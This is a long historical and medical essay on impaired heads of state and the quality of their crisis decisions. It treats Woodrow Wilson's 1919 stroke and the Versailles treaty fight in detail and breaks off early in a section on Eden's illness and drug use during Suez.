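# Illness and cognitive decline in heads of state, and the quality of their decisions in crises

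## What counts as an impaired leader, and how common it is

Many heads of state and government have stayed in office while seriously ill. Some had had strokes, some were losing their memory, and some governed on sedatives, amphetamines or alcohol. Woodrow Wilson in the United States, Leonid Brezhnev in the Soviet Union and Mao Zedong in China are among the best-known examples. Often the leader, his doctors or his staff hid the illness from the public, and sometimes from the rest of the government. Such cases matter mainly in crises, when one person or a handful of people must decide quickly. A US president, for instance, can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent.

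A leader is impaired when disease, drugs or ageing reduces their ability to take in information, weigh options, decide or follow through. Illness doesn't always do this, and a leader with a slow-growing cancer may not be impaired at all. Heavy drinking can impair an otherwise healthy leader for a night. In the Duke Chronicle article *Duke psychiatrists warn against speculating on Trump's mental fitness for office* (2018), the psychiatrist Marvin Swartz puts fitness for the presidency "on a different axis" from illness, since many people with a mental illness do their jobs well. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues take the same view of psychiatric disorders in *Mental incapacity in high office* (2025). They add that many democracies have no settled standard for measuring fitness to govern, and that their legal provisions for incapacity are vague, untested or missing.

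### The kinds of impairment

Much of a leader's work in a crisis draws on executive function, the mental abilities used to plan, hold several things in mind, restrain impulses and change course. Suppose three ministers each propose a plan. The leader has to remember the first while listening to the third, keep his temper with the minister who contradicts him, and drop the plan he prefers if a cable brings news that undermines it. Someone whose executive function is failing may still speak fluently, recognise old colleagues and tell familiar stories, so a short public appearance can go well.

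A stroke destroys brain tissue suddenly, when a blood vessel blocks or bursts, and its effect on judgment depends on where the damage lies. Damage on the left side of the brain often takes away language, while damage on the right can leave speech intact but disturb attention and the ability to read other people. Some patients also develop anosognosia, an inability to recognise their own disability caused by the brain damage itself. Asked by a doctor to raise both hands, a woman with a paralysed left arm raises the right one and sincerely reports that both are up. In a leader, the condition removes the simplest safeguard, which is noticing the illness and resigning. Paul Deschanel, the French president who began to behave strangely in 1920, kept enough insight to step down, as Förstl (2020) notes in *Aging Heads of State*. Förstl thinks frontotemporal dementia seems the likeliest diagnosis.

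Dementia is a decline in memory or thinking severe enough to end independent daily life. Its forms damage judgment in different orders:

- Vascular dementia, which comes from strokes or from poor blood supply to the brain, tends to slow thought and weaken planning early, and often worsens in steps with better days between.
- Alzheimer's disease usually attacks new memories first, so that a leader may argue well about events of thirty years ago and lose the morning's briefing by noon.
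- Frontotemporal dementia tends to change conduct before memory. Tact and restraint go, and the patient takes risks he would once have refused.
- The dementias of Parkinson's disease and of Lewy bodies (abnormal protein deposits in nerve cells) bring alertness that rises and falls, sometimes within a day.

Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline that does not yet prevent independent daily life. A retired accountant who still drives, shops and pays his bills may have it if he now has trouble following a long contract and remembers fewer words from a list than others his age. The definition is based on daily life, which is much less demanding than governing a country in a crisis. Förstl argues that even the absence of mild cognitive impairment is too low a standard for a job that demands mental and physical strength over years.

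Motor disease can lead an onlooker to the opposite error, mistaking a sound mind for an impaired one. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which kills the nerve cells that control the muscles, and early Parkinson's disease may make speech slurred or faint while leaving thinking largely intact, although some patients with either disease decline mentally. Even if the leader's mind is sound, his orders may be unreliable because he depends on whoever claims to understand him. A spouse, doctor, secretary or aide in this position is a gatekeeper, someone who controls who and what reaches the leader and what goes out in his name.

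Depression does harm mostly by making leaders put off decisions, because it drains their energy, slows their thinking and makes every option look hopeless. The University of Otago gives the example of Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, who spent his last year in office isolated at home.

Drugs and alcohol differ from most of these conditions in that their effects wear off, so a diagnosis is of little use without knowing the leader's state at the time of the decision. Sedatives dull alarm as well as anxiety and can erase memory of a conversation. Stimulants raise energy and confidence more than they improve judgment, and they reduce sleep. Alcohol loosens restraint. Drugs and alcohol also interact with disease. Robert Muldoon, New Zealand's prime minister from 1975 to 1984, drank heavily while taking medicine for diabetes. The common diabetes tablets of that time could, with alcohol,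 lower blood sugar enough to cause confusion (Horrocks, Thomson and Wilson, 2025, *Case studies of health-impaired prime ministers in Aotearoa New Zealand*).

Some impairment is reversible. William Howard Taft, US president from 1909 to 1913, disappointed people who had expected vigour, which Förstl attributes to obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Taft lost weight after leaving office and became an impressive chief justice. The British politician and physician David Owen has proposed another kind of impairment, hubris syndrome, a personality change that he traces to holding power.

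### What a good crisis decision requires

Because luck can make a sound decision fail or a reckless one succeed, a leader's mind is better judged by how he reached a decision than by results alone. The test is whether he looked for information, including the unwelcome kind, compared more than one option, let people who disagreed speak, revised his view when the facts changed, and made sure someone carried out the decision. Each step leaves some trace in minutes, diaries and cables, and each can fail separately. For example, a sedated leader may listen politely but never follow through, while a leader on stimulants may carry out his first idea without considering others.

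Political scientists have tried to test whether good decision procedures lead to better outcomes. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined presidential decisions in 19 crises since the Second World War for seven symptoms of defective decision making, and concluded that better procedure went with better outcomes. New evidence on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, later cast doubt on both the scoring and the criteria. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, used case studies to code the procedure in 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. How the deciding group was structured and how it handled information were both related to outcomes, for the national interest and for the level of international conflict. The situation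 the group faced mattered very little.

Having separate people rate outcomes was sensible, but it does not fully prevent hindsight bias, because whoever codes a case from published histories usually learns the outcome, as do the historians who wrote them. The link between procedure and outcome is probably real, but it is a tendency across many cases and cannot show that a leader's impairment caused any particular failure. It also concerns groups, and a capable cabinet may make up for a weak leader if the leader allows it to.

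### Three questions for every case

To get from a leader's illness to a claim about history takes three questions:

1. What was wrong with the leader, and how well is it documented?
2. What did he decide, or fail to decide, while he was in that state?
3. Would a healthy leader with the same views have acted differently?

The words "with the same views" are the most important part of the third. Many healthy leaders have chosen badly out of ideology, pride or bad information, and comparing a sick hawk with a healthy dove can't isolate the effect of sickness. The useful comparisons are with the leader's own earlier conduct and with what healthy colleagues of the same outlook were urging at the time.

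Two New Zealand cases from Horrocks and colleagues show how much the answers can differ. Joseph Ward, a former prime minister and once a respected finance minister, opened his party's election campaign in Auckland on 17 October 1928, aged 72 and diabetic. During the speech he asked his son whether the lights had failed. He spoke for another 14 minutes, during which he promised to borrow £70 million in London for railways and land settlement. The promise contradicted his party's financial policy and surprised its own candidates. Confusion related to his diabetes is a possible cause, though no one tested his blood that night. Even without a test, the third question has a fairly clear answer, because a healthy Ward would very likely have kept to the policy he was there to announce. The speech would count as a success if judged by its immediate result, since he became prime minister two months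 later, but the money proved impossible to raise.

Muldoon's impairment is far better documented than Ward's, because television viewers saw it. On the evening of 13 June 1984 he poured himself brandies during an angry meeting with a rebellious member of his party, called a snap election against the wishes of the party's leaders, and slurred his words on television at about one in the morning. He lost the election heavily. Yet Muldoon was autocratic even when sober, and his quarrel with the rebel over his parliamentary position was real. He might have called an early election anyway, though perhaps not that night.

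Failures to decide are harder still to attribute to illness. Ward, New Zealand's prime minister, was ill in bed on 28 December 1929 when police in Western Samoa, which the country then administered, shot and killed 11 people. He considered suppressing the news, and the cabinet did not agree to send a ship until 31 December. But his entire ministry was away on holiday, so a healthy prime minister might also have been slow.

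### The limits of diagnosis at a distance

A retrospective diagnosis is one that a doctor or historian makes from documents, without examining the patient. Many historians distrust the practice. One of them, Roger Cooter, dismissed it as "inherently condescending", according to *Making Modern Migraine Medieval*. Critics also commonly complain that the diagnoses follow medical fashion. Since 1899 doctors have given the composer Frédéric Chopin five different respiratory diagnoses and five psychiatric ones, which critics attribute more to the discovery of new diseases than to new facts about him.

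Muramoto (2014), in *Retrospective diagnosis of a famous historical figure*, answers that the critics expect too much of diagnosis in general, because even a doctor with a living patient forms a hypothesis, holds it with some degree of probability, and revises it. Muramoto advises naming the syndrome, meaning the pattern of symptoms, and leaving the underlying disease open unless there is good reason to specify it. This rule suits political history, where whether a leader could follow a briefing matters more than whether Alzheimer's disease or small strokes prevented him, and witnesses need no medical training to report that he couldn't follow one. The concern that diseases change over the centuries also matters little for leaders of the last hundred years, whose symptoms, in Förstl's view, are much easier to translate into modern terms than those of earlier monarchs. The lack of an examination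 remains a limitation. Jonathan Davidson, a Duke psychiatrist who has studied dead presidents and prime ministers through their biographies, cautioned in the Duke Chronicle that such sources are no substitute for an hour's conversation with the patient.

Hindsight distorts the evidence. Readers who know that a leader died with dementia tend to see early signs of it in forgotten names from ten years earlier, and readers who know that a policy failed tend to look for an illness to explain it. The best protection is dated testimony written before the outcome was known. It also helps to check whether the supposed symptom was present on days when the leader made good decisions.

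Witnesses are also hard to trust, because most of them had something to gain. Michael Joseph Savage, New Zealand's prime minister from 1935, was dying of colon cancer by the start of 1940. His colleague John A. Lee described him as threatening to fight members at a party meeting, and told him that physical illness had made him mentally sick. But Lee wanted the leadership himself, as Horrocks and colleagues point out. The loyalists were no more reliable. Savage's deputy, Peter Fraser, declared on 16 January that the prime minister was "again in full health", and the party newspaper was still calling him fit on 7 March, 20 days before he died. Official bulletins are suspect too. When Norman Kirk, prime minister from 1972 to 1974, was coughing up blood from a clot in his lung, he swore the doctor to secrecy and the bulletin listed his illness as "flu".

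### How common impairment is

The most direct attempt at a count covers leaders whose mistakes could do the most harm. Nick Wilson, George Thomson and Matt Boyd reviewed biographical material on the health of 51 dead leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states and published their results in BMC Research Notes in July 2025. Eight died in office of chronic disease, five of them from heart attacks or strokes. (SciTechDaily's *Dementia, Depression, and the Nuclear Button* wrongly adds the five to the eight.) Another 15 left office alive, with health as a confirmed or possible reason, and the researchers judge that illness plausibly impaired the performance of all 15. The two groups make up 23 of the 51 leaders, or 45%. The eight who died in office had an average of 3.9 recorded health conditions each, and the 15 who left alive had an average of 2.9.

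The published percentages for the two groups don't fit a base of all 51 leaders. The eight who died of disease in office are given as 17%, which fits a base of 47. The other 15 are given as 38%, which fits a base of 39, the number who left office alive. Those 39 plus the eight deaths from disease make 47, so the remaining four leaders must have died in office in some other way, presumably by assassination or accident. John F. Kennedy, whose health the researchers discuss, would be one. Excluding the four is reasonable, since a murdered leader had no chance to fall ill later, but the headline 45% is a share of all 51. Without the four, it would be 49%.

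More importantly, the 23 are leaders whose health ended, or may have ended, their time in office, whether or not it impaired their thinking. The total includes a leader who died of a sudden heart attack, though he may have been thinking clearly an hour before, and it may leave out one who governed badly through a long illness but served out his term. François Mitterrand of France stayed until his term ended in 1995, although his doctor had concluded in late 1994 that he could no longer carry out his duties. The 45% figure is therefore good evidence that serious illness is common among such leaders, but weak evidence of how many were impaired at any given moment.

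Davidson, Swartz and a colleague reviewed biographical sources on the 37 US presidents up to 1974 and found that 18 met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, about the same rate as in the general public, according to Duke Today's *An Old Paper on Presidential Mental Health Gets New Attention* (2018). They required symptoms that fitted the diagnostic definition, persisted, and visibly altered the president's personality, relationships or capacity for work. In ten of the 18, the disorder appeared during the presidency, and in most of those ten it "probably impaired job performance", according to the paper as quoted by History News Network. By this study, at most ten of the 37 presidents were probably impaired in office, fewer than the 18 that newspapers tend to cite.

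In *Downing Street Blues*, a book on 31 British prime ministers, Davidson found significant psychiatric problems in 75% and estimated that 42% were impaired while in office, though he found only a few cases in which the illness led to catastrophe. *Mental health of UK Members of Parliament in the House of Commons* summarises another study, which rated the biographies of 46 statesmen and found only 15.2% free of any psychopathology over a lifetime. Rates of 49%, 75% and 85% depend a good deal on each researcher's threshold for counting a problem. Davidson's estimates of impairment in office are lower and more relevant, but they also rely on biographers' impressions.

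Förstl surveyed the ages of national leaders by region for 1990, 2000, 2010 and April 2020, and found no general rise. The exceptions were sub-Saharan Africa, where the average age rose steadily, and the Gulf states, where the average for six heads of state rose from 62 in 1990 to 70 in 2020. In Western Europe, twelve prime ministers averaged 51 in 2020, while presidents and monarchs averaged 67. Age raises the risk of dementia, so these figures suggest where impairment may be more likely, but they do not measure leaders' cognitive ability.

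Förstl also lists 30 prominent politicians from the twentieth century onward with "cognitive challenges", with the year of first symptoms and a suspected diagnosis for each. For seven of them, including Margaret Thatcher and Jacques Chirac, the symptoms began only after they had left office. Mao's entry lists a motor disease but no cognitive diagnosis. For Algeria's Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the table dates the first symptoms to 2005, but the earliest stroke mentioned in the text was in 2013. Förstl calls his evidence anecdotal, and because he chose the 30 for their illnesses, the list can't show how common impairment is among leaders. It does show that the problem occurs in elected governments, dictatorships, communist states and the papacy.

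## Woodrow Wilson after his stroke, 1919–1921

On 2 October 1919 Woodrow Wilson, the US president, had a stroke that paralysed the left side of his body. He was 62, and he served the remaining 17 months of his second term mostly from a bed or a chair. His wife and his doctor let the country believe he was exhausted. In November 1919 and March 1920 the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, the peace settlement with Germany. This also kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the international body Wilson had campaigned for. Both times Wilson had urged his own party to vote against a version of the treaty that most Republicans would accept. Doctors and historians have argued since 1970 about whether his illness explains why he opposed it.

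### The course of the illness

Wilson had been having odd attacks for more than twenty years. In 1896, while teaching at Princeton, he developed weakness and pain in his right hand and could not use it properly for about four months. In 1906 he suddenly lost most of the sight in his left eye. He had trouble with one arm or the other several more times, including in 1913, his first year as president. Doctor Zebra's *Health and Medical History of President Woodrow Wilson* lists about eight such events before 1916. The list is drawn from a 1981 biography by the neurologist and psychiatrist Edwin Weinstein, who blamed disease of the arteries supplying the brain. In 1915 an eye specialist, George de Schweinitz, found signs of high blood pressure and hardened arteries, according to University of Arizona Libraries' *Woodrow Wilson*.

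On 3 April 1919, at the Paris peace conference, Wilson developed violent coughing and a fever of 103°F (39.4°C). His doctor and close friend Cary Grayson, a navy admiral, diagnosed influenza. Grayson described the following night as "a very bad night" (*Cary T. Grayson Diary*, 1919). According to a popular 1964 book that gives no sources for particular statements, when Wilson got up again he suspected the French servants of spying, worried about furniture being stolen, and policed the use of official cars that he had earlier encouraged his staff to take out for pleasure. The same book reports that he continued to do brilliant work. A high fever can leave a patient confused for days, but inflammation of the brain or a small stroke could also explain the behaviour. Nobody examined him in a way that would establish the cause.

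Against Grayson's advice, Wilson set out by train on 3 September on a speaking tour of nearly 10,000 miles to win public support for the treaty. He had severe headaches and double vision on the way. On the morning of 25 September, Grayson noticed that the left side of Wilson's face drooped slightly, though it was gone when he looked again. In Pueblo, Colorado, that day, Wilson struggled to speak and lost his train of thought. Grayson insisted on returning to Washington.

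The best evidence about the stroke is *Dr. Dercum's Memoranda* (Dercum, 1919), a set of notes by Francis Dercum, a Philadelphia neurologist who reached the White House that afternoon. Dercum recorded that Wilson got out of bed with a numb left leg and sank to the floor, and that the weakness spread to his arm and face over the following hours. Dercum found the arm and leg completely limp, with no feeling towards the hand and foot. He diagnosed a "severe organic hemiplegia", a one-sided paralysis from physical damage, probably caused by a clot in the right middle cerebral artery, which supplies most of the outer surface of the right half of the brain. The slow onset and steady breathing made a bleed unlikely.

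Later accounts often describe the first days more dramatically than Dercum's notes do. Lockhart and Satya-Murti (2026), in *"Neurasthenia" and the concealment of Woodrow Wilson's strokes*, include unconsciousness and the loss of half the field of vision. Dercum's notes record drowsiness but no loss of consciousness. He suspected a loss of vision on the first day, but de Schweinitz tested for it two days later and found none.

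Dercum heard no defect in Wilson's speech and noted no decline in his mental faculties from one visit to the next. On 18 October Wilson answered questions "readily, cheerfully and accurately" and made a pun about his "abominable" muscles. But Dercum only asked him to put out his tongue, show his teeth, move his limbs and answer simple questions. He did not test whether Wilson could follow an argument for half an hour or change his mind when the facts changed, and Wilson was not well enough for such a test. On 11 October, a day when Dercum recorded his mind as unchanged, Grayson (1919) wrote in *Note on President's Health* that Wilson had trouble swallowing and that speaking was an exertion for him.

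### What a right-sided stroke spares

Language usually survives a stroke on the right side of the brain, but that side is heavily involved in recognizing the state of one's own body and combining separate facts into a view of the whole situation. A patient with a large stroke on the right may therefore answer every question correctly and still misjudge what is going on. Some patients take remarks too literally, or can't revise their first interpretation when they get new information.

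When a senator tells a president that he could vote for a treaty if its wording on war were clearer, a healthy politician hears an offer, but a patient with this kind of damage may hear only a complaint and reply fluently, perhaps even wittily, that the wording is fine. Lockhart and Satya-Murti point out that the stroke had spared Wilson's language and humour, which are the abilities visitors usually rely on to judge someone's mind.

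Weinstein thought that Wilson also denied his disability, and many writers have attributed this to anosognosia, an unawareness of disability caused by brain damage. The notes from the sickroom give this limited support. When a nurse told Dercum on 11 October that the president had moved his left leg, Wilson interrupted to say that the movement was "purely mechanical", and a week later he complained of tingling on that side. He knew that he could not control his leg. He may still have overestimated his general fitness, since he later hoped for a third term, but his doctor and his wife had kept the severity of the stroke from him. His doctor's assurances that he was recovering could explain his optimism without brain damage.

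### Government from the sickroom

The day after the stroke, Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, asked Wilson's private secretary, Joseph Tumulty, what was wrong. Tumulty pointed to his own left side. Lansing said Vice President Thomas Marshall should take over if the president was disabled, but Tumulty and Grayson refused to help. On 6 October Lansing took the unprecedented step of calling the cabinet together without the president. According to HistoryNet, he asked his colleagues who was to decide whether the president was disabled, and whether the cabinet should run the government in the meantime, but they answered neither question.

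The cabinet sent for Wilson's physician, Cary Grayson, who told them that Wilson's mind was "not only clear but very active" and that he suffered from indigestion and "a depleted nervous system". Grayson added that the president was annoyed about the meeting and wanted to know who had authorised it. *Woodrow Wilson's hidden stroke of 1919* (Menger, Storey and colleagues, 2015) reports that Grayson also refused to sign a statement of disability, which ended any discussion of succession. The secretary of war, Newton Baker, assured Grayson that the cabinet had only been dealing with unfinished business.

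Lansing's first question had no answer in law. The Constitution provided for the vice president to act if the president was unable to, but, as Klein notes, it did not say who could declare him unable. The Twenty-fifth Amendment filled that gap in 1967. Marshall dreaded looking like a usurper and decided to act only if Congress declared Wilson incapacitated and if Grayson and the president's wife, Edith Wilson, agreed, which gave a veto to the two people hiding the illness.

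Those around Wilson told the public that he had neurasthenia, or nervous exhaustion, because it sounded honourable. It was a fashionable complaint among people who did mental work, and its symptoms were so vague that almost anything fitted. Lockhart and Satya-Murti found that Dercum, who had privately diagnosed organic paralysis, denied to the newspapers that the president had any organic disease or "cerebral lesion". When Senator George Moses wrote in a letter, correctly, that Wilson had a brain lesion, Grayson would neither confirm nor deny that the letter was genuine. The Evening Post's *President Wilsons Health* (1919) attributed the spreading rumours to the lack of a diagnosis. The public first learned of the stroke in February 1920, from Hugh Young, a urologist who had treated Wilson.

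Papers for the president went to Edith Wilson, who withheld whatever she feared would upset him, including the newspapers. Officials got their memoranda back with notes in her handwriting and could not tell whether the decisions were his or hers. She later insisted that she had never made "a single decision regarding the disposition of public affairs", but she admitted to deciding alone what he would see, and when asked how, she said she "just decided".

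Menger and colleagues describe one act that Wilson apparently did not consent to, the veto of the Volstead Act, which Congress had passed to enforce the prohibition of alcohol. In October 1919, at Edith Wilson's urging, Tumulty and the agriculture secretary, David Houston, wrote the veto message in the president's name. (Menger and colleagues misdate the veto to 1918.) The message agreed with Wilson's known views. More often, nobody acted on his behalf. Twenty-eight bills became law without his signature, and there is no sign that he knew of the attorney general's mass arrests of suspected communists that November. A healthy president with Wilson's opinions might have let the arrests happen, but he would have had the chance to stop them.

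By early December Lansing had sent Mexico a letter that nearly threatened war over the detention of an American consular agent, and he told a Senate committee that he had not consulted Wilson since September. Albert Fall, a Republican senator who had been shouting in the chamber that "Mrs. Wilson is president", arranged to be sent to the White House to discuss Mexico. He went on 5 December with Gilbert Hitchcock, the Democrats' leader on the treaty. *How Edith Wilson Kept Herself—and Her Husband—in the White House*, an excerpt published in Smithsonian magazine, describes a rehearsal the staff held that day. They covered Wilson's left side with a blanket, put the Senate's report on Mexico within reach of his good hand, lit the visitors' chairs and left the bed in shadow.

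*Fall and Hitchcock Interview with the President on the Peace Treaty* (Grayson, 1919) gives a different version, in which Wilson had every light in the room turned on and talked with the senators for more than 45 minutes. Grayson wrote at the time but was defending his own bulletins, while the account of a room in shadow comes from the later recollection of Ike Hoover, the White House usher. The best-known exchange, in which Fall said that he had been praying for Wilson and Wilson supposedly asked, "Which way, Senator?", is also doubtful. The biographer John Milton Cooper observes in *When a secret president ran the country* that neither Grayson nor Edith Wilson put the joke in the memoranda they wrote that day.

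Fall told reporters that the president seemed "in excellent trim, both mentally and physically". He had hoped to find the opposite, which makes his report much more credible, but it is evidence only that Wilson could hold a friendly conversation on a subject he had prepared. By some accounts, Fall did most of the talking. A right-hemisphere stroke would be expected to spare the ability to hold such a conversation.

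In February 1920 Wilson forced Lansing to resign, citing the cabinet meeting of four months earlier, which he called an "assumption of presidential authority". Wilson's illness explains this pretext better than it explains the decision itself, since the two men had disagreed about the war and the peace, and Wilson had thought of dismissing Lansing in September, before the stroke. Grayson had told the cabinet in October that Wilson was annoyed about the meeting. If this was true, the long delay is strange, so Wilson may have learned of the meeting only later. Either way, the resignation removed the only cabinet member who had openly asked whether the president could govern.

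At two in the morning on 13 April 1920, Wilson called his doctor, Grayson, to his bedside and said that if he was "only half-efficient" he ought to hand over to Vice President Marshall. Grayson (1920), in *Cary T. Grayson Diary*, wrote that he answered by listing everything the president was doing, and persuaded him to hold a cabinet meeting to restore his confidence. Wilson held the meeting the next day, his first with the cabinet since the stroke. Grayson's diary entry for 14 April (1920) describes Wilson enjoying himself and twice waving Grayson away when he came to end the meeting. But Houston, by then treasury secretary, thought Wilson had "difficulty in fixing his mind on what we were discussing".

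Wilson had an earlier chance to resign. Edith Wilson claimed that she raised the idea with Dercum soon after the stroke, and that he advised against it because her husband would lose his greatest incentive to recover. According to Krattenmaker, who interviewed the historian Arthur Link in 1991, Link concluded from editing Wilson's papers that Wilson would have resigned if his wife had not vetoed it. If so, Wilson understood his condition better than the people protecting him did.

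### The refusal to compromise

The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Most Republicans, led by Henry Cabot Lodge, would vote for it only with 14 reservations attached. The most important concerned Article 10 of the League's covenant, under which members promised to defend one another's territory and independence. Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261* records that, under this reservation, the United States would assume no obligation to do so by force or economic pressure, though Congress could still choose to act in a particular case. The practical difference was modest, since the Constitution already reserved declarations of war to Congress, but Wilson regarded the promise as the heart of the League.

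Hitchcock came to Wilson's bedside on 17 November, two days before the vote. Grayson had read Lodge's resolution aloud to the president, so this time Wilson had heard the other side's text. Grayson (1919) noted in *Hitchcock interview with the President on the Peace Treaty* that Wilson called it "a nullification of the Treaty and utterly impossible". Wilson told Hitchcock that Democrats should vote against it and that he would pocket the treaty if the Senate passed it in that form, according to The History of the Twentieth Century's *1919 The United States IV* (2020). Wilson's letter to Hitchcock, dated the next day, reached the press, and Lodge had it read in the Senate before the vote.

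On 19 November the treaty with the reservations failed by 39 votes to 55. Wilson's Democrats voted against it, as did the "irreconcilables", the senators who wanted no League at all. The Senate agreed by 63 to 30 to reconsider, and Sunday Magazine's *If the Treaty is Rejected -- What Then?* (1919) gives the second vote on this version as 41 to 51. The treaty without reservations then failed by 38 to 53, with Lodge's Republicans now opposed.

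Four months later, on 19 March 1920, many Democrats broke with Wilson, and the treaty with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35. It fell seven votes short of approval, as findingDulcinea reports, because two-thirds of the 84 senators voting was 56. If seven of the Democrats who followed Wilson had changed sides, the Senate would have approved the treaty. Wilson would still have had to complete the ratification, and he had said that he would not.

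Many people had urged Wilson to compromise. Friends told Edith Wilson that he was destroying his own project, and she begged him to "get this awful thing settled", but he treated the suggestion as a betrayal of principle. Other advice may never have reached him. Colonel Edward House, for years his closest adviser, wrote in late November 1919 to suggest that he leave the reservations to the Senate, and got no answer. According to American Heritage's *Memorandum January 5 1938*, House believed that Grayson and Mrs Wilson had resented his influence since 1918. But Wilson no longer trusted House, and told Grayson in April 1920 that House had been "going wrong" since Paris. House's letters might therefore have changed nothing even if Wilson had received them.

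### Stroke or character

Weinstein set out the medical explanation in 1970 and developed it in a 1978 article with Link and the psychologist James Anderson, and later in his biography. He argued that small strokes damaged the left side of Wilson's brain from 1896 onwards and the right side from 1913. In his account, the poor blood supply made Wilson irritable and rigid, first in his quarrels as president of Princeton and later in Paris. The stroke of October 1919 left him denying his condition and, as Kirkus Reviews' *Woodrow Wilson* summarises the book, reducing complex issues "to all-or-none questions of right or wrong". Weinstein thought it "almost certain" that a healthy Wilson would have found a compromise.

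The article attacked Alexander and Juliette George, whose *Woodrow Wilson and Colonel House* (1956) had attributed the same behaviour to Wilson's personality. The Georges argued that a demanding father had damaged Wilson's self-esteem and that he used power to repair it. In their account, he could be flexible and shrewd while seeking office, but once he held it, determined opposition stirred up his buried anger at his father and he demanded complete submission. Their main example from before the presidency was Princeton, where Wilson fought a dean, Andrew West, over the site and character of a new graduate college until he had exhausted his own support.

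Friedman's *Woodrow Wilson and Colonel House and Political Psychobiography* (1994) follows the dispute in detail. Some of the best evidence for the Georges comes from Link, who in 1947 had compared Wilson's refusals to compromise at Princeton and over the League, calling the first "almost Princeton's undoing" and the second "the nation's undoing". The Georges also pointed out an inconsistency in their critics' 1978 article, which defended Wilson's stand at Princeton as reasonable on the merits but also attributed his conduct there to brain damage. The two claims conflict because the more reasonable his stand was, the less reason there is to explain it by a stroke.

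The medical account of Wilson's rigidity depends on the early strokes, because without them he was just as rigid in the Princeton quarrel, when his brain was healthy. The Georges therefore sought a second medical opinion from Michael Marmor, an eye specialist, who argued in 1982 that the evidence for strokes before 1919 was weak and that the arm and eye troubles had more ordinary explanations. *Issues in Wilson Scholarship* (George, Marmor and George, 1984) examined the references to early "strokes" in the published edition of Wilson's papers, where Link had presented the diagnoses as established fact.

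Marmor's doubts are reasonable. Pain is unusual in a stroke of the kind Weinstein proposed for 1896, and Wilson, who wrote a great deal by hand, blamed a later attack on too much writing. Blindness in one eye points to a problem in the eye or its blood supply, since a stroke further back in the brain causes partial loss of vision in both eyes. The early attacks are therefore poor evidence of damage to his judgment, although his arteries may still have been diseased, and a diseased vessel in the eye is itself a warning sign. By 1988 Weinstein and Link had both accepted medical explanations different from the one they had proposed together.

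History News Network reports a theory that poor circulation was causing episodes of dementia as early as 1917, and Link told Krattenmaker in 1991 that Grayson's newly found medical records showed that Wilson was confused and forgetful in the months before October 1919. An earlier onset would explain more of Wilson's mistakes, but it must also be reconciled with his successes. His supposed stroke in 1913, for example, came at the start of the year in which he got the Federal Reserve system through Congress. The Virginia Quarterly Review similarly objected that Weinstein's biography is at its best on the dark periods but does little to explain the triumphs.

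The Georges' theory has a weakness too, since nobody can test whether Wilson repressed anger at his father, who died in 1903. But the pattern they described doesn't depend on the theory. After early successes, Wilson had repeatedly turned disagreements into contests of principle, including while he was healthy enough to run a university.

Personality explains Wilson's conduct at Princeton better than illness does, though his position also had some merit. His suspicions in Paris fit illness better, because they were petty, came on suddenly and followed a high fever. In the treaty fight, character accounts for his refusal to weaken Article 10. He had objected to weakening it before the stroke, and his words to Hitchcock in November showed that he understood the text. The stroke is a much better explanation for his failure to negotiate a compromise. Before the tour he had privately given Hitchcock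 some interpretive reservations he could accept, and he had begun talks with moderate Republicans. After the stroke he was too weak for the long meetings in which a president learns what a wavering senator will settle for, and his wife was turning most visitors away.

The psychiatrist Jerrold Post proposed in 1983 that disease of the brain's arteries had magnified traits Wilson already had. Friedman finds this view the most persuasive, and an addendum to Wilson's published papers later described something similar, a "disease-induced accentuation of his personality". Post's view fits the evidence better than either of the original positions, but it is harder to refute because almost any stubborn act by a sick man will count in its favour.

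A healthy Wilson with the same convictions would probably still have rejected Lodge's text in November 1919. By March 1920, after four months of bargaining and needing only seven more votes, he might well have got a treaty he could sign, but Weinstein's "almost certain" is too strong given Wilson's history. The argument about Vice President Marshall is stronger. Link thought Marshall could have reached a compromise if Wilson had died or resigned, and that judgment doesn't depend on the location of the clot or on how Wilson's father had treated him. Marshall had no personal crusade to defend, and the moderates' objections were, in Link's view, relatively minor. If Link was right, Grayson's answers to the cabinet on 6 October were among the decisions that did most to keep the United States out of the League.

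## Eden at Suez and Kennedy in 1961–62: illness, drugs and crisis decisions

Anthony Eden was the British prime minister during the Suez crisis of 1956, and John F. Kennedy was the US president during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Both had illnesses that flared up and took drugs that wore off, whereas Wilson's stroke left permanent damage. Eden was 59 and Kennedy 45, and neither showed signs of dementia. Their crises were short, so historians can compare the timing of their fevers and prescriptions with their decisions almost day by day.

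### Eden's illness and his drugs

In April 1953 a London surgeon removed Eden's gall bladder. Afterwards his common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, was partly blocked. Morris (2006), in *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'*, blames a slip of the surgeon's hand, but Time's *Medicine* (1953) suggested that the duct might have been misshapen to begin with or have healed badly. A second operation on 29 April failed, and an American specialist, Richard Cattell, operated again in Boston.

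The repair did not last. When bile can't drain, bacteria multiply in it and may enter the blood. The resulting infection, cholangitis, brings sudden high fever, shivering and pain, and a severe attack can also cause confusion. Eden's fevers returned within six months of his becoming prime minister in April 1955. According to Hennessy (1996), in *'The Colonel and the Drawing Room'*, Eden's parliamentary aide Robert Carr recalled visiting him in his bedroom about ten months before the Suez crisis and finding him with a temperature of 102°F (38.9°C).

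For decades there were only rumours about what Eden took, until David Owen, the physician and former foreign secretary, obtained a document by Eden's doctor from the family papers. It confirmed a prescription for Drinamyl, a tablet combining the stimulant dextroamphetamine with the barbiturate sedative amobarbital. Eden had told the cabinet on 9 January 1957, the day he resigned, that since July he had considerably increased his drugs and also the stimulants "necessary to counteract the drugs". He was resigning on health grounds, so he had a motive to stress his illness, but hardly one to invent the stimulants.

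Amphetamine helps a tired person most with dull tasks that need steady attention, and much less with weighing alternatives. It also causes jitteriness, which might warn a patient that he is overstimulated, but the barbiturate in Drinamyl reduced this effect. As the stimulant wears off, the patient may become low and irritable, and if he can't sleep he may take a sedative, wake up groggy and need another stimulant. The pharmacologist Malcolm Lader told Morris that people on Drinamyl become disinhibited and act out of character, and that larger doses can cause paranoia.

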